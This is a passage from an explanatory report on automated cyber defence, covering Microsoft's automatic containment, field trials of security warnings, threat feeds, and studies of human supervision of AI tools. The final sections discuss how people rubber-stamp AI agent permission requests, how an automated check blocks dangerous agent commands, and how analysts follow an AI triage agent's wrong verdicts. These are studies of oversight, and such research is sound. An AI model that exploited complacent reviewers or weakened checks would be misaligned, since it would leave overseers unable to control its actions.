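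A better trial would not be very hard to run. Software could randomly either block each low-regret indicator or only watch it and raise an alert if anything connected. After a few months, the number of connections to the watched indicators would give a rough estimate of how many the blocks had prevented, and an analyst could check how many of the observed connections were real attacks. Participants would give up some protection during the trial, but only against addresses they had never contacted.

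### Software that disables accounts and isolates machines

Blocking an address does little against an intruder with a stolen administrator account. Security companies now sell software that restricts accounts and machines without waiting for approval. One example is automatic attack disruption, part of Microsoft's Defender security products.

It does not act on a single indicator. Microsoft describes software that combines signals from laptops, logins, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and then contains them. It has several ways of doing so:

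- It can contain an account, so that protected machines refuse the account's attempts to reach them. The account itself stays active elsewhere.
- It can disable an account altogether.
- It can contain a device or internet address, so that an infected machine, including one without Microsoft's software, can't reach the protected ones.
- It can isolate a laptop.

In the attack on the bank, containing the administrator's account would probably be less disruptive than disabling it. The card settlement job might still run, depending on how the job connects to other machines.

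Staff can reverse all of these actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes buttons for releasing a device and re-enabling a user, and a log of everything the software has done. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, isolation also ends by itself after a set time, which limits the damage if nobody notices a mistake.

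Customers may have less control over attack disruption than they expect. Microsoft lets them choose how much automation to apply to each group of devices. The "semi" level sounds as though a person must approve each action, but Microsoft's setup guide says attack disruption still acts without manual approval at that level. To exempt a group, the customer has to turn off automated response for it, which Microsoft recommends for only a few devices.

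### How fast it acts, and what happens next

Microsoft's most detailed timing comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. In August 2026 Microsoft reported that its software had isolated a laptop there 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The software took 102 seconds to connect the signals and choose an action, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it. No analyst took part. QNET saw no further malicious activity, and the head of technology at its parent group praised the result in Microsoft's article.

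That beats the average breakout time of 29 minutes in 2025, though not the fastest, 27 seconds. The clock started only at the alert. Microsoft's timeline has the user opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, while the alert came at 09:23, so the intruder's code may have had up to 53 minutes on the laptop before the 128 seconds began. (Elsewhere in the same article, Microsoft puts the start of the malicious program at about 09:23.)

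A ransomware attack on a global shipping company in February 2025 shows a similar gap. Microsoft (2025) describes the attack in a heading as stopped in less than two minutes, and reports that encryption lasted one minute and eight seconds. But 14 minutes passed between the first observation and the disruption of the attack. If both periods ended together, Microsoft could already see signs of the attack almost 13 minutes before encryption started. Waiting may have been reasonable, because early signs are often false alarms, but a high threshold for acting gives an intruder time even when no person has to approve the response.

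Containment also doesn't remove an intruder. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an educational institution with over 2,000 protected devices. The intruder already controlled one administrator account when the attack became visible. On the second day, after the intruder had stolen more passwords, the software contained five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to log in or reach other machines.

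The intruder returned on the fifth day with other stolen accounts and tried to use Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to an organisation's computers. The first malicious policy turned off parts of Microsoft's protection. The software responded by pausing new policies on 700 devices, and protected about 85% of devices from the malicious one. Ten minutes later the intruder tried to spread ransomware through a second policy, which reached no devices. A simultaneous attack over ordinary file-sharing connections encrypted about 3% of the machines it targeted.

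This is a strong result, and it seems worth pausing policy changes for a few hours to get it. But the first containment had also given the institution three days to remove the intruder. Microsoft doesn't say what the staff did in that time, but the intruder still had working administrator accounts on the fifth day, so any clean-up was incomplete. Fast containment is much less useful if people then treat the incident as over.

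An intruder broke into a public-sector organisation's network in June 2025 and reached the directory's store of login details within 24 hours. Each time Microsoft's software contained an account, the intruder switched to another, at one point gaining access to at least 14 servers. Midway through the attack, Microsoft turned on a feature that restricts accounts whose passwords an intruder has probably stolen, without waiting for anyone to misuse them. The attack stopped on 28 July.

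Microsoft credits the new feature with changing the outcome. That is plausible, since the intruder then had to look for new passwords, but one attack before and after a change is weak evidence. The feature also locks out accounts that have done nothing suspicious yet, and Microsoft does not say how many legitimate users lost access.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an attack on a multinational in early 2024. The company had Microsoft's software on about 2,100 user devices and a competitor's on about 1,000 servers. Microsoft reports that in the second wave the attacker encrypted all the servers but less than 1% of the user devices. The software may not explain the whole gap, because servers and user devices differ in ways that affect an attack, and the attacker may have concentrated on the servers. Microsoft also chose which case to publish, and a competitor could presumably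 find one with the opposite result.

### How often it contains the wrong account

Microsoft now puts its confidence in its containment actions at 99% or higher, based on real use. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. In 2025 it gave a figure of more than 99.99%. The two numbers may measure different things, because the older one described confidence that an attack was under way, and software can correctly detect an attack but still disable the wrong person's account.

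In 2025 Microsoft reported that it was disrupting 35,000 incidents a month and had contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If 1% of the incidents were false alarms, there would be 350 mistaken disruptions a month, compared with three or four if the rate were 0.01%. The same article also gives a 300% fall in customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted, which is impossible, so its other figures deserve some caution.

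Microsoft takes sensible steps to keep errors down. It first runs new detectors in a mode that records what they would have done, then releases them gradually, and experts review the results. But Microsoft also decides which detections count as correct, partly from its own models' output. If a model mistakes an administrator's unusual maintenance work for an attack, the same mistake could lead Microsoft to count the detection as correct. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed.

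An average precision of 99% can hide a high error rate on the accounts that matter most. Suppose 2% of containments involve administrator accounts like the one at the bank, and half of those are mistakes. If the software makes no other errors, its overall precision is still 99%. Such mistakes are plausible because administrators routinely do things that intruders also do, such as running commands on other people's machines. The bank should ask Microsoft for separate error rates for administrators, service accounts and ordinary users.

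The bank can't settle the question from its own experience. Even if the software contains ten accounts in a year, all correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Only somebody with data from many customers can check a claim of 99%, and for now that is mostly the software's maker. An independent body could check it by sampling containments at random, including those that customers reversed, and asking the customers what happened.

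Attackers may also deliberately provoke a mistaken containment. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS Institute, describes how this could cut off an organisation's own access. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the paper warns that in certain conditions an attacker could use Microsoft's new function to disable every user account.

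Enriquez calls for limits on what such systems can do and for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges. Microsoft's software lets customers exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses from automatic blocking, but Microsoft advises against it, since an intruder can use an excluded account without automatic interruption. The bank still needs at least one exclusion so that somebody can log in and undo a mass lockout. It could keep an emergency administrator account that nobody uses for daily work, store its password in a safe, and have any login to it ring the duty manager's phone.

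## Notification studies: whether warned organisations act

Unlike an order to isolate a laptop, which takes effect within seconds, a warning does nothing until somebody reads it and acts. Suppose the fictional bank traces its stolen files to the hijacked server in the dental practice abroad. Software could find a contact address and email a warning almost at once, for almost nothing, but it is much less certain that the practice would then clean its server. Since 2014, researchers have tested such warnings by emailing some owners of vulnerable systems, leaving others alone, and checking later which systems were still vulnerable.

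### What an email achieves

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, became public in April 2014. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords. Three weeks later, researchers scanning the internet still found more than 200,000 vulnerable servers, not counting devices such as home routers. They randomly split about 4,600 contacts for the affected networks into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had fixed at least one server, compared with 26.8% of the group not yet emailed.

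Seventeen recipients answered a short survey, and all had known about Heartbleed before the email came. Most often they had missed the servers it listed or did not control them directly, so the list of machines was probably the useful part of the message.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, contacted thousands of network operators about three less famous problems: industrial control equipment open to the internet, firewalls with a gap for newer-style internet addresses, and servers that attackers can use to flood others with traffic. After two weeks, a detailed email had roughly tripled the share of operators who fixed industrial equipment and raised the share who fixed firewalls 2.4-fold. It made no difference for the flooding servers, whose owners had already been targeted by several earlier campaigns. Even in the best group, only 18% of operators did anything,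 and many of those fixed only some of their machines.

Two later trials tested websites. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) covered more than 44,000 of them. Nearly all had flaws in WordPress, a popular publishing program, but 925 had flaws in their own code. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, covered 24,000 more. Some of these had WordPress flaws, and the owners of others had accidentally published the folder holding the site's source code and history, which sometimes contained passwords. The last column below shows how many owners the researchers had to warn to get one more to act.

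| Problem and year of the warnings | Fixed without a warning | Fixed after a warning | Warnings per extra fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 26.8% | 39.5% | 8 |
| WordPress flaws, 2016 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 40 |
| Flaws in a site's own code, 2016 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10 |
| Published source code, 2017 | 13.0% | 24.1% | 9 |
| WordPress flaws, 2017 | 14.2% | 16.5% | 43 |

The share of flaws fixed after the 2016 WordPress warnings was twice the share fixed after the warnings about sites' own code, but the WordPress warnings made only about a quarter as much difference. Many WordPress sites update themselves, so a lot of the flaws would have disappeared without a warning. A warning service that reports only how many recipients fixed the problem can therefore look effective while achieving very little.

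The most recent comparison found no effect. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, examined 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations from the outside in March 2026 and sent individual reports about 43 of their domains. By November, organisations that had received a report had fixed 52% of the serious problems, and the others had fixed 54%. Vallet and Monnier did not choose the recipients at random. They could also recheck only 79 problems, so the true effect could plausibly be a gain of 20 percentage points or a loss of 24. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier trials, though it does suggest that nobody should rely on a single email to get problems fixed.

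Emails that lead to one extra fix for every eight or ten sent are still worth sending when software writes them, but they are a poor way to protect any one organisation. If a bank needs a dental practice to take down stolen files tonight, it should telephone the practice.

### Finding someone who can fix it

*Hey, You Have a Problem* reports that only 2,064 of the 35,832 website warnings in the 2016 campaign (5.8%) reached anyone. Owners who read a warning fixed the flaw about 40% of the time, so failed delivery was a much bigger problem than owners ignoring what they read.

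Spam filters are one reason warnings go unread. In one group of emails, Stock and colleagues included an image that loaded from their own server so they could see who opened the message. For the sites with published source code, the image loaded for 10% of recipients using Google's mail service and 37% of those using smaller providers, probably because Google filtered out many of the messages. The filtering was understandable, since a stranger was emailing thousands of people about a security problem and asking them to follow a link.

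Researchers often send warnings to standard addresses such as "security@" or "webmaster@", which many organisations have never set up. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) describes 9,746 emails to websites that had published API keys, the passwords one program uses to log in to another. 58% of the emails bounced. The researchers searched by hand for contacts at 68 important sites that no email had reached, including banks, hospitals and government bodies, and found a working address for 61. An AI agent could probably do that search now for a few cents per site, which might help more than any improvement to the wording of the warnings.

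A warning sent to a correct address can still reach the wrong person. Public records for the dental practice's server would probably name a data centre, which rents the machine to a hosting company. That company rents space on it to a web agency, which built the practice's site three years ago and has since lost touch. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in eleven countries about what happens to these warnings. Nearly all of them knew about such warnings, and most handled them routinely. They usually acted when a site was already doing harm, for example by hosting a fake login page. They saw a flaw that an attacker might use one day as the customer's problem, and might forward the email or do nothing.

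This is annoying but not unreasonable, because a company that charges a few euros a month for hosting can't repair its customers' programs, and a repair it didn't understand might break the site. The bank should therefore begin its warning with the harm already under way. "Your server holds stolen bank records" is likely to get a faster answer than "your server runs an old version of WordPress", even though the second explains the first.

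Researchers have also sent warnings through national response teams, the public bodies that coordinate incident response in each country, with mixed results. In the trial by Li and colleagues, 9.8% of operators emailed directly about the firewall gap had acted within two days, compared with 3.1% of those contacted through national teams and 1.4% of those the US team was supposed to reach through its counterparts. The US team's results were no better than sending nothing, and one foreign team said it had never received anything from the US team.

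*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) is much more encouraging about the same route. It concerns a setting that lets outsiders change the records directing traffic to a website. In the second of three campaigns, the researchers wrote to 168 national teams and linked to a page where each could compare its country's progress with that of others. By the end, 97.96% of the vulnerable domains were safe, but only 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that hold the records. A few big operators probably ran servers for thousands of domains each, so a handful of people could secure most of the vulnerable domains. The researchers had no unwarned group for comparison, and the campaigns ran long enough that some owners would have fixed the setting anyway. Still, contacting a national team seems worth trying when it can identify the few operators responsible for most of the vulnerable domains and has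 some standing with them.

### Detail, trust and reminders

A warning needs enough detail for the recipient to check it. Li and colleagues compared a short email, a short email with a link, and a long email that explained how they had found the problem and how to fix it. The long email did about 56% better than the short ones after two days, though the gap later narrowed and could have been chance. About one recipient in six followed the link. Stock and colleagues sent a friendly, non-technical note that mentioned a security problem and asked whom to contact. More people asked for the report than in any other group, but among sites with published source code, 20.4% fixed the problem, compared with 25.8% of those sent a plain technical email.

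Adding a digital signature to the warning emails to prove who had sent them didn't raise the overall share of fixes. German and Dutch operators responded better to English than to their own languages, and several survey respondents said that a translated message from an American university had looked like a scam.

The sender's identity matters a little. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), website owners received letters or emails about a breach of privacy rules. Within two months, 59.7% of owners complied when the sender was a university law group, compared with 54% when it was a computer science group. The rate for a private citizen was in between. A randomised trial with 581 hacked German websites found that any warning helped and that the sender and the framing made little difference. The hosting companies also told Stivala and colleagues that the sender mattered little.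 They looked for evidence, such as log entries or a demonstration of the flaw, and examined a report with good evidence even if it came from a private address, though they looked more closely if the address was made of random characters.

Overall, 56.6% of the warned owners in the privacy trial complied, against 9.2% of the others, a far bigger effect than in the mass-email trials. Careful contact data is probably part of the reason, since only 3.5% of the first letters and 5.8% of the first emails were undeliverable. The possibility of a fine may also have motivated owners. The researchers offered a tool with which owners could test their own sites, and just under half of them used it. Going by the published percentages, about four in five of those who used it complied, compared with about one in three of the rest. Owners who were going to act anyway were more likely to try the tool, so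 it doesn't explain the whole gap. It also lets a suspicious recipient confirm the problem without trusting the sender. A bank could offer something similar by telling the dental practice which file to look for and where.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that warnings sent by post work better than those sent by email. It also tested the effect of describing how an attacker could use the flaw. Within a month, 45.3% of owners whose message included the description had fixed everything, compared with 52.0% of those whose message left it out and 4.3% of those who received no message. The drop came mostly from one type of flaw, and the description seemed to help with the others, though the groups were small. Post is too slow for warning about an intruder who will leave within days, but it looks worth the postage for a flaw that may stay open for a year.

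A first reminder can help, but there is little reason to send many. Li and colleagues wrote again after a month to operators who hadn't acted, to no effect. Stock and colleagues sent two reminders about the published source code, and more owners acted after the first but not after the second. Software can easily keep sending reminders, but this mainly makes the recipient's spam filter more likely to block the sender.

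Language models make it easy to write a different warning for each reader. In *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025), 130 people rated AI-written notices of varying length and difficulty. Both beginners and experts rated notices of medium difficulty highest for clarity and for how much they made them want to act. Participants didn't have to fix anything, so the ratings may not predict what people would do. A better test would randomly send AI-written or standard warnings to owners of real vulnerable systems and count the fixes. Criminals can use the same models to write fake warnings, so fluent and personal wording may soon matter less than evidence the recipient can check.

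### When ignoring a warning has a consequence

The best results came from a warning that people could not easily ignore. In 2017 and 2018, an internet provider and researchers randomly divided 123 home customers into three groups. All had devices infected with Mirai, a program that takes over devices such as cameras and uses them to attack others. The provider emailed 40 customers and quarantined another 40, redirecting their connection to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. It did not notify the other 43 for two weeks.

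After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had clean devices, compared with 77% of those who were emailed and 74% of those who were not warned, so the email had no measurable effect. The median infection lasted 26 hours for quarantined customers and 66 hours for those who received no warning. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which helps explain why so many customers had clean devices without being warned.

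*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied customers whose servers attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Emails to network operators about this problem had failed completely, but 87% of quarantined customers fixed it, as did 76% of those who got only an email. More than half of the customers who heard nothing also stopped appearing as vulnerable, though the paper attributes this partly to servers that come and go.

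Quarantine disconnects customers and tells them why, so a false alarm takes a whole household offline. The provider in the Mirai trial limited this harm by letting customers restore their connection immediately by filling in a form saying what they had done in response. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff instead. The software could act without approval because customers could overrule it in minutes. The provider never quarantined business customers, whose connections may support a card terminal or a clinic's phone line.

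Even a visible fix may be incomplete. Two weeks after the emails about published API keys, the number of keys on the warned sites had fallen by half, from 1,405 to 706. The usual decline was about 10% a month, so the emails very probably helped, although the researchers had no unwarned group for comparison. But deleting a key from a web page doesn't disable it, so anyone who copied it earlier can still log in. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%. After 172 days it was down by 44%, while the number on public display had climbed back to 1,019, which *Keys on Doormats* attributes to accidental republication. Automated follow-up should therefore check for the danger itself, where the law allows such a test, as well as for visible evidence of it.

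### Government warning services

Governments are better known than universities, hold intelligence that others don't, and can send someone in person. One of CISA's two ransomware services scans for internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware groups are known to use and tells the owners. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings, and owners then fixed, shielded or disconnected 852 of the systems, or 49%. That is well above the rates in most of the email trials. However, CISA had no unwarned group for comparison, and around a quarter of the operators in the Heartbleed trial had acted within days without any email. The real effect of the warnings is probably much smaller than 49 percentage points, but still worthwhile.

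The other service warns organisations that an intruder is already inside their network and may be about to encrypt their files. CISA gets tips from researchers and companies, and its regional staff call the victim. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. They are urgent, specific and about harm already under way, which are the qualities the hosting companies said they respond to. They also help the many victims who don't spot a break-in themselves. But it is hard to know how many attacks the calls prevented, because an intruder who leaves without encrypting anything may have been planning only to steal data.

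Organisations that register for the UK's Early Warning service give the NCSC their internet addresses and a contact, and the NCSC notifies them when those addresses appear in its data as vulnerable or infected. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge that would ask every major organisation to join the service, make security a board responsibility and require basic certification from suppliers. The speech included no figures for notices sent or acted on.

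Registration avoids the delivery problem that ruined the 2016 campaign, since each member has supplied an address and expects to hear from the NCSC. But it also tends to attract organisations that already take security seriously. A dental practice with one part-time IT contractor is unlikely to sign up, and probably needs the warnings more. A government could reach such firms through internet providers, which have their customers' phone numbers.

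### Feeds that software reads

In principle, a machine-readable feed removes the need for a human reader. The largest public experiment is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US government set up after the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Members send indicators to CISA, whose software passes them to other members within minutes, free of charge.

Few organisations used it. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%. The system had depended heavily on one federal agency, which supplied a large share of the indicators until it stopped because of security concerns about the transfer. The technology worked well enough, but members had little reason to contribute because, as with the bank and its peers, other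 firms get the benefit of the sender's work.

Private feeds have a different weakness. In a 2020 comparison of two leading commercial suppliers, covering 22 attacker groups that both tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both feeds. Low overlap alone doesn't show whether the companies saw different victims, which would be a reason to buy both feeds, whether each missed nearly everything, or whether many of the indicators were wrong.

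If feeds rarely agree, a playbook that waits for a second source before blocking an address will never get confirmation for most true indicators. This is another reason for the bank to rely on the low-regret method instead.

Feeds also list harmless addresses. An earlier comparison of free feeds found that some included addresses of content delivery networks, which store copies of popular websites close to their visitors. One such address may serve thousands of sites, so blocking it would do far more harm than good, even if an attacker has used it. A feed's supplier can automatically screen out the best-known shared addresses, but recipients still need their own allow lists.

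### More notices than people can read

Anyone who can scan the internet can now send warnings to the organisations they find. Several of the hosting companies that Stivala and colleagues interviewed said that spam filled the inbox they used for warnings. Others received claims without evidence, or requests for payment from self-described researchers. One owner complained about teenagers who think it is dangerous for a server to reveal its version number. Each bad report takes a few minutes to reject, and a company that has rejected fifty is likely to read the next one less carefully, even if it reports something serious, such as stolen bank files.

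Some of the strain falls on people who write software rather than run it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosure, which brings a new flaw to those who can mitigate it, from notification, which tells owners about a known flaw that remains in their systems. A notified owner can usually install an existing fix, but an open-source maintainer who receives a disclosure, often unpaid, has to work out whether the flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break the program for other users.

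*SoK* (2026), a review of AI systems that find software flaws, gives fix rates of 5% to 26% for programmes that sent reports to outside maintainers in bulk. The lowest rate is for the Anthropic reports that went straight to maintainers. The programmes differed in the age and severity of the flaws, so the figures don't prove that bulk sending causes the backlog of unfixed reports. Fix rates were also low before language models. But a maintainer who fixed two reports a year out of ten will not be able to fix 200 out of a thousand.

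Recipients with paid staff respond better. Three software companies fixed flaws in their own products at many times their earlier rate, according to *SoK*, and the team behind Google's Chrome browser handled reports faster when they credited an AI system. So a report isn't inherently unwelcome because a machine found the flaw. Problems arise when the people reporting flaws automate their work and the people who have to fix them can't.

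Suppose a volunteer maintainer has five hours a week for security reports and needs an hour to check each one. If ten reports arrive each week, five go unread, and after ten weeks the backlog is fifty. If a third of the reports are wrong, the maintainer spends more than an hour and a half a week disproving them. Senders could check each report, include a tested fix, and hold new reports until the maintainer has dealt with the old ones. They should still send reports of severe flaws immediately. Holding reports back would make the senders' published totals grow more slowly, which may discourage them from doing it.

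### Which notices can go out without review

Private warnings to the owner of a vulnerable or infected machine are good candidates for full automation. A false warning wastes a few minutes of the owner's time and nobody else need know, whereas holding a true one for review leaves the machine exposed for longer. A person should still approve the template, the contact list and a sample of the findings before the software sends 24,000 copies, because a mistake in the test found at that stage takes an afternoon to fix and doesn't damage the sender's reputation.

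Intermediaries need more care, because they may act on a warning in ways the sender never intended. During the 2016 campaign, some hosting companies threatened to take customers' websites offline unless the customers quickly fixed the flaw, and the researchers had to write to the companies to explain. An automated notice to a hosting company should state whether the sender wants the company to forward a message or remove something. A request to remove something should come from a person unless the content is unmistakably malicious.

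Software can also send indicators to peers without review if the sending firm has checked that few people could have a legitimate use for the address and each notice has an expiry date. Corrections should also go out automatically, provided the recipient can verify who sent them, because a mistaken block stays in place while a correction waits for approval. The signature matters more on a correction than on an ordinary warning, because an intruder who could forge corrections would get all the blocks lifted.

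A person should approve any notice that names a victim. The bank's peers need the address of the hijacked server but rarely need to know that it belongs to a dental practice. If the name leaks, patients may hear about the stolen records from a newspaper before the practice knows what happened. A correction to a wrong name will also reach fewer people than the original notice.

Accusations need even more caution. The trail from the bank leads to the dental practice's server, so software that follows traffic would report the dentists as the thieves. Attackers use other people's machines for this reason, and some plant false clues. Software can report that files went to a certain address at a certain time, but saying who was responsible takes evidence from outside the network and a person who will answer for the claim if it is wrong.

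The last case is an instruction to a whole sector. Suppose the intruder's fake support tool has the same name as a genuine product, and the sharing centre's software tells 300 banks to switch that product off. If they all complied, their helpdesks would lose the means to repair employees' computers on a Friday night, during an attack. Website owners readily ignore a university's warnings, but many banks would obey the centre within the hour because they trust it, know its number and may have to explain to a regulator why they did nothing. The centre should have a duty officer who can phone two or three members to ask what the product does before the message goes to the rest.

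## Studies of people supervising automated defence

The sharing centre's duty officer and the fictional bank's analyst, who approves payment shutdowns, are useful safeguards only if they notice when the software is wrong. The bank's worked examples assumed that an analyst catches 80% or 90% of false alarms. People did much worse in two recent experiments that measured something similar.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong suggestion. Complacency means ceasing to check because the machine is usually right. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from handling too many alerts, most of them false. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews research on the first two and describes analysts who rely on automation so much that they stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict it. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent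 this. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

### When the assistant is wrong

The most informative experiment on automation bias among security analysts is Microsoft's test of its own product. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails. One group of 52 worked alone. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. The other 59 got the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had sorted them.

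The agent had made no mistakes on the real emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue, a "safe" verdict on a malicious email and a "malicious" verdict on a safe one, both with plausible explanations. The aided analysts knew that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "safe" ones were right.

The aided analysts finished the whole queue 11% faster, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute, is for an agent that makes no mistakes and analysts who never see the emails it clears. The product does hide those emails from analysts, and most of the gain comes from skipping them. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain was about threefold.

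Accuracy was mixed. If analysts saw only the emails that this less accurate agent flagged, 88% of those they called malicious really were, against 42% for analysts working alone. But they found 70% of all malicious emails, against 79%, a difference that could be chance. The effect of the agent's mistakes is clearer when analysts judged the whole queue:

| Agent's verdict | Aided analysts who judged the email wrongly | Unaided analysts who judged it wrongly |
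|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Safe", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Safe", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly judged an email safe, the share of analysts who missed the attack nearly tripled. Its wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect on analysts' judgements, so Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's warnings without checking them. But they caught fewer than half of its false alarms. The analysts could examine only saved copies of strangers' emails. A bank's own staff would probably do better because they can call the employee.

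Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers safe, since analysts tend to agree with it, but this seems premature because the aided analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. At the published rates, showing them the whole queue would raise the share of attacks found from 70% to about 81%, though they would have to read five times as many emails. An option that takes less work is to give a sample of the cleared emails to someone who can't see the agent's verdict, because unaided analysts caught 83% of those attacks.

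### After fifty requests

The best data on complacency come from programming. In manual mode, Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, asks the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The important measure is how many harmful requests people refuse, which Anthropic also tested. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.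 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That drop is consistent with complacency, but tiredness could also explain it. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own systems. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

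The approval formula gives a rough estimate of what such a review is worth. In the bank's example of a payment alert that is 60% likely to be true, asking an analyst is worth the cost only if the analyst catches at least 23% of false alarms. An analyst who caught 13.6% would save the bank $109,000 on average, but asking would cost $180,000. The bank would do better to shut down payments without asking, or to improve how it consults the analyst.

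A request to shut down payments might come once a year, and the analyst would presumably think about it. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so people do reject some kinds of request. But people also have preferences about plans, and many of the rejections may have had nothing to do with danger.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn the requests off. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that let it run some commands without asking, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

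### More alerts than anyone can read

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and most of those false positives are what practitioners call benign triggers, where the detection rule works as designed but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a folding side table whose description contained the words "drop table", also the database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, and the analysts couldn't turn the rule off.

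A benign trigger reflects less badly on the tool than an error, but an automatic response to it would do just as much harm. A more accurate detector wouldn't help much with the side table, because somebody has to know what the customer sells to recognise the trigger as benign.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking every alert burns analysts out and then makes them indifferent, citing the Target breach, where staff ignored a genuine alarm. They also say that most centres avoid automatic action because false alarms have made staff distrust their tools. These claims are plausible, but interviews can't show how many attacks tired analysts miss.

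*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 115 million alerts collected over four years, about 79,000 a day, at a security centre that protects a US supercomputing facility. Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of real attacks there between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. If attacks were spread evenly, there were more than two million alerts for each one. No team can read 79,000 alerts a day, so software must first discard or group nearly all of them, and people review only what the software selects.

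### What analysts use language models for

Analysts seem to want help understanding an alert more than they want a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months, an average of fewer than two per analyst per week. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of technical details and gather context. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, reports in *AI cybersecurity study* that they preferred evidence that supported their own decisions.

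This is encouraging, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) points out that records of use don't measure whether the decisions were right. That survey also summarises an earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices, who worked 26% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's assistant. Microsoft was again evaluating its own product, and participants knew whether they had the assistant.

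Context can also mislead analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help could save effort and read better. An analyst who relies on an incomplete summary may approve a response that leaves the intruder another way in, as with the incomplete repair plans that language models wrote for compromised servers.

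For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks from language models. One manager described how people could skip a review because it's easier, see nothing go wrong, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making the decisions without anybody noticing. Others blamed time pressure, inexperience, and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

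Most of those interviewed wanted models to err towards raising the alarm and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. But over a whole shift, it leaves the people who are supposed to catch the mistakes with more false alarms to check. Some practitioners also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is a problem if novices use it most.

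### Approve each action or set limits

Practitioners disagree about whether approval gates are worth keeping. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites Anthropic's 93% approval rate as evidence that people no longer provide a meaningful check. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands, which would make individual approval impractical. The alternative is for people to set limits on what software may do and review the results afterwards. Claude Code's automatic mode works roughly this way, with an automated check that blocks risky commands. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must return to asking the user.

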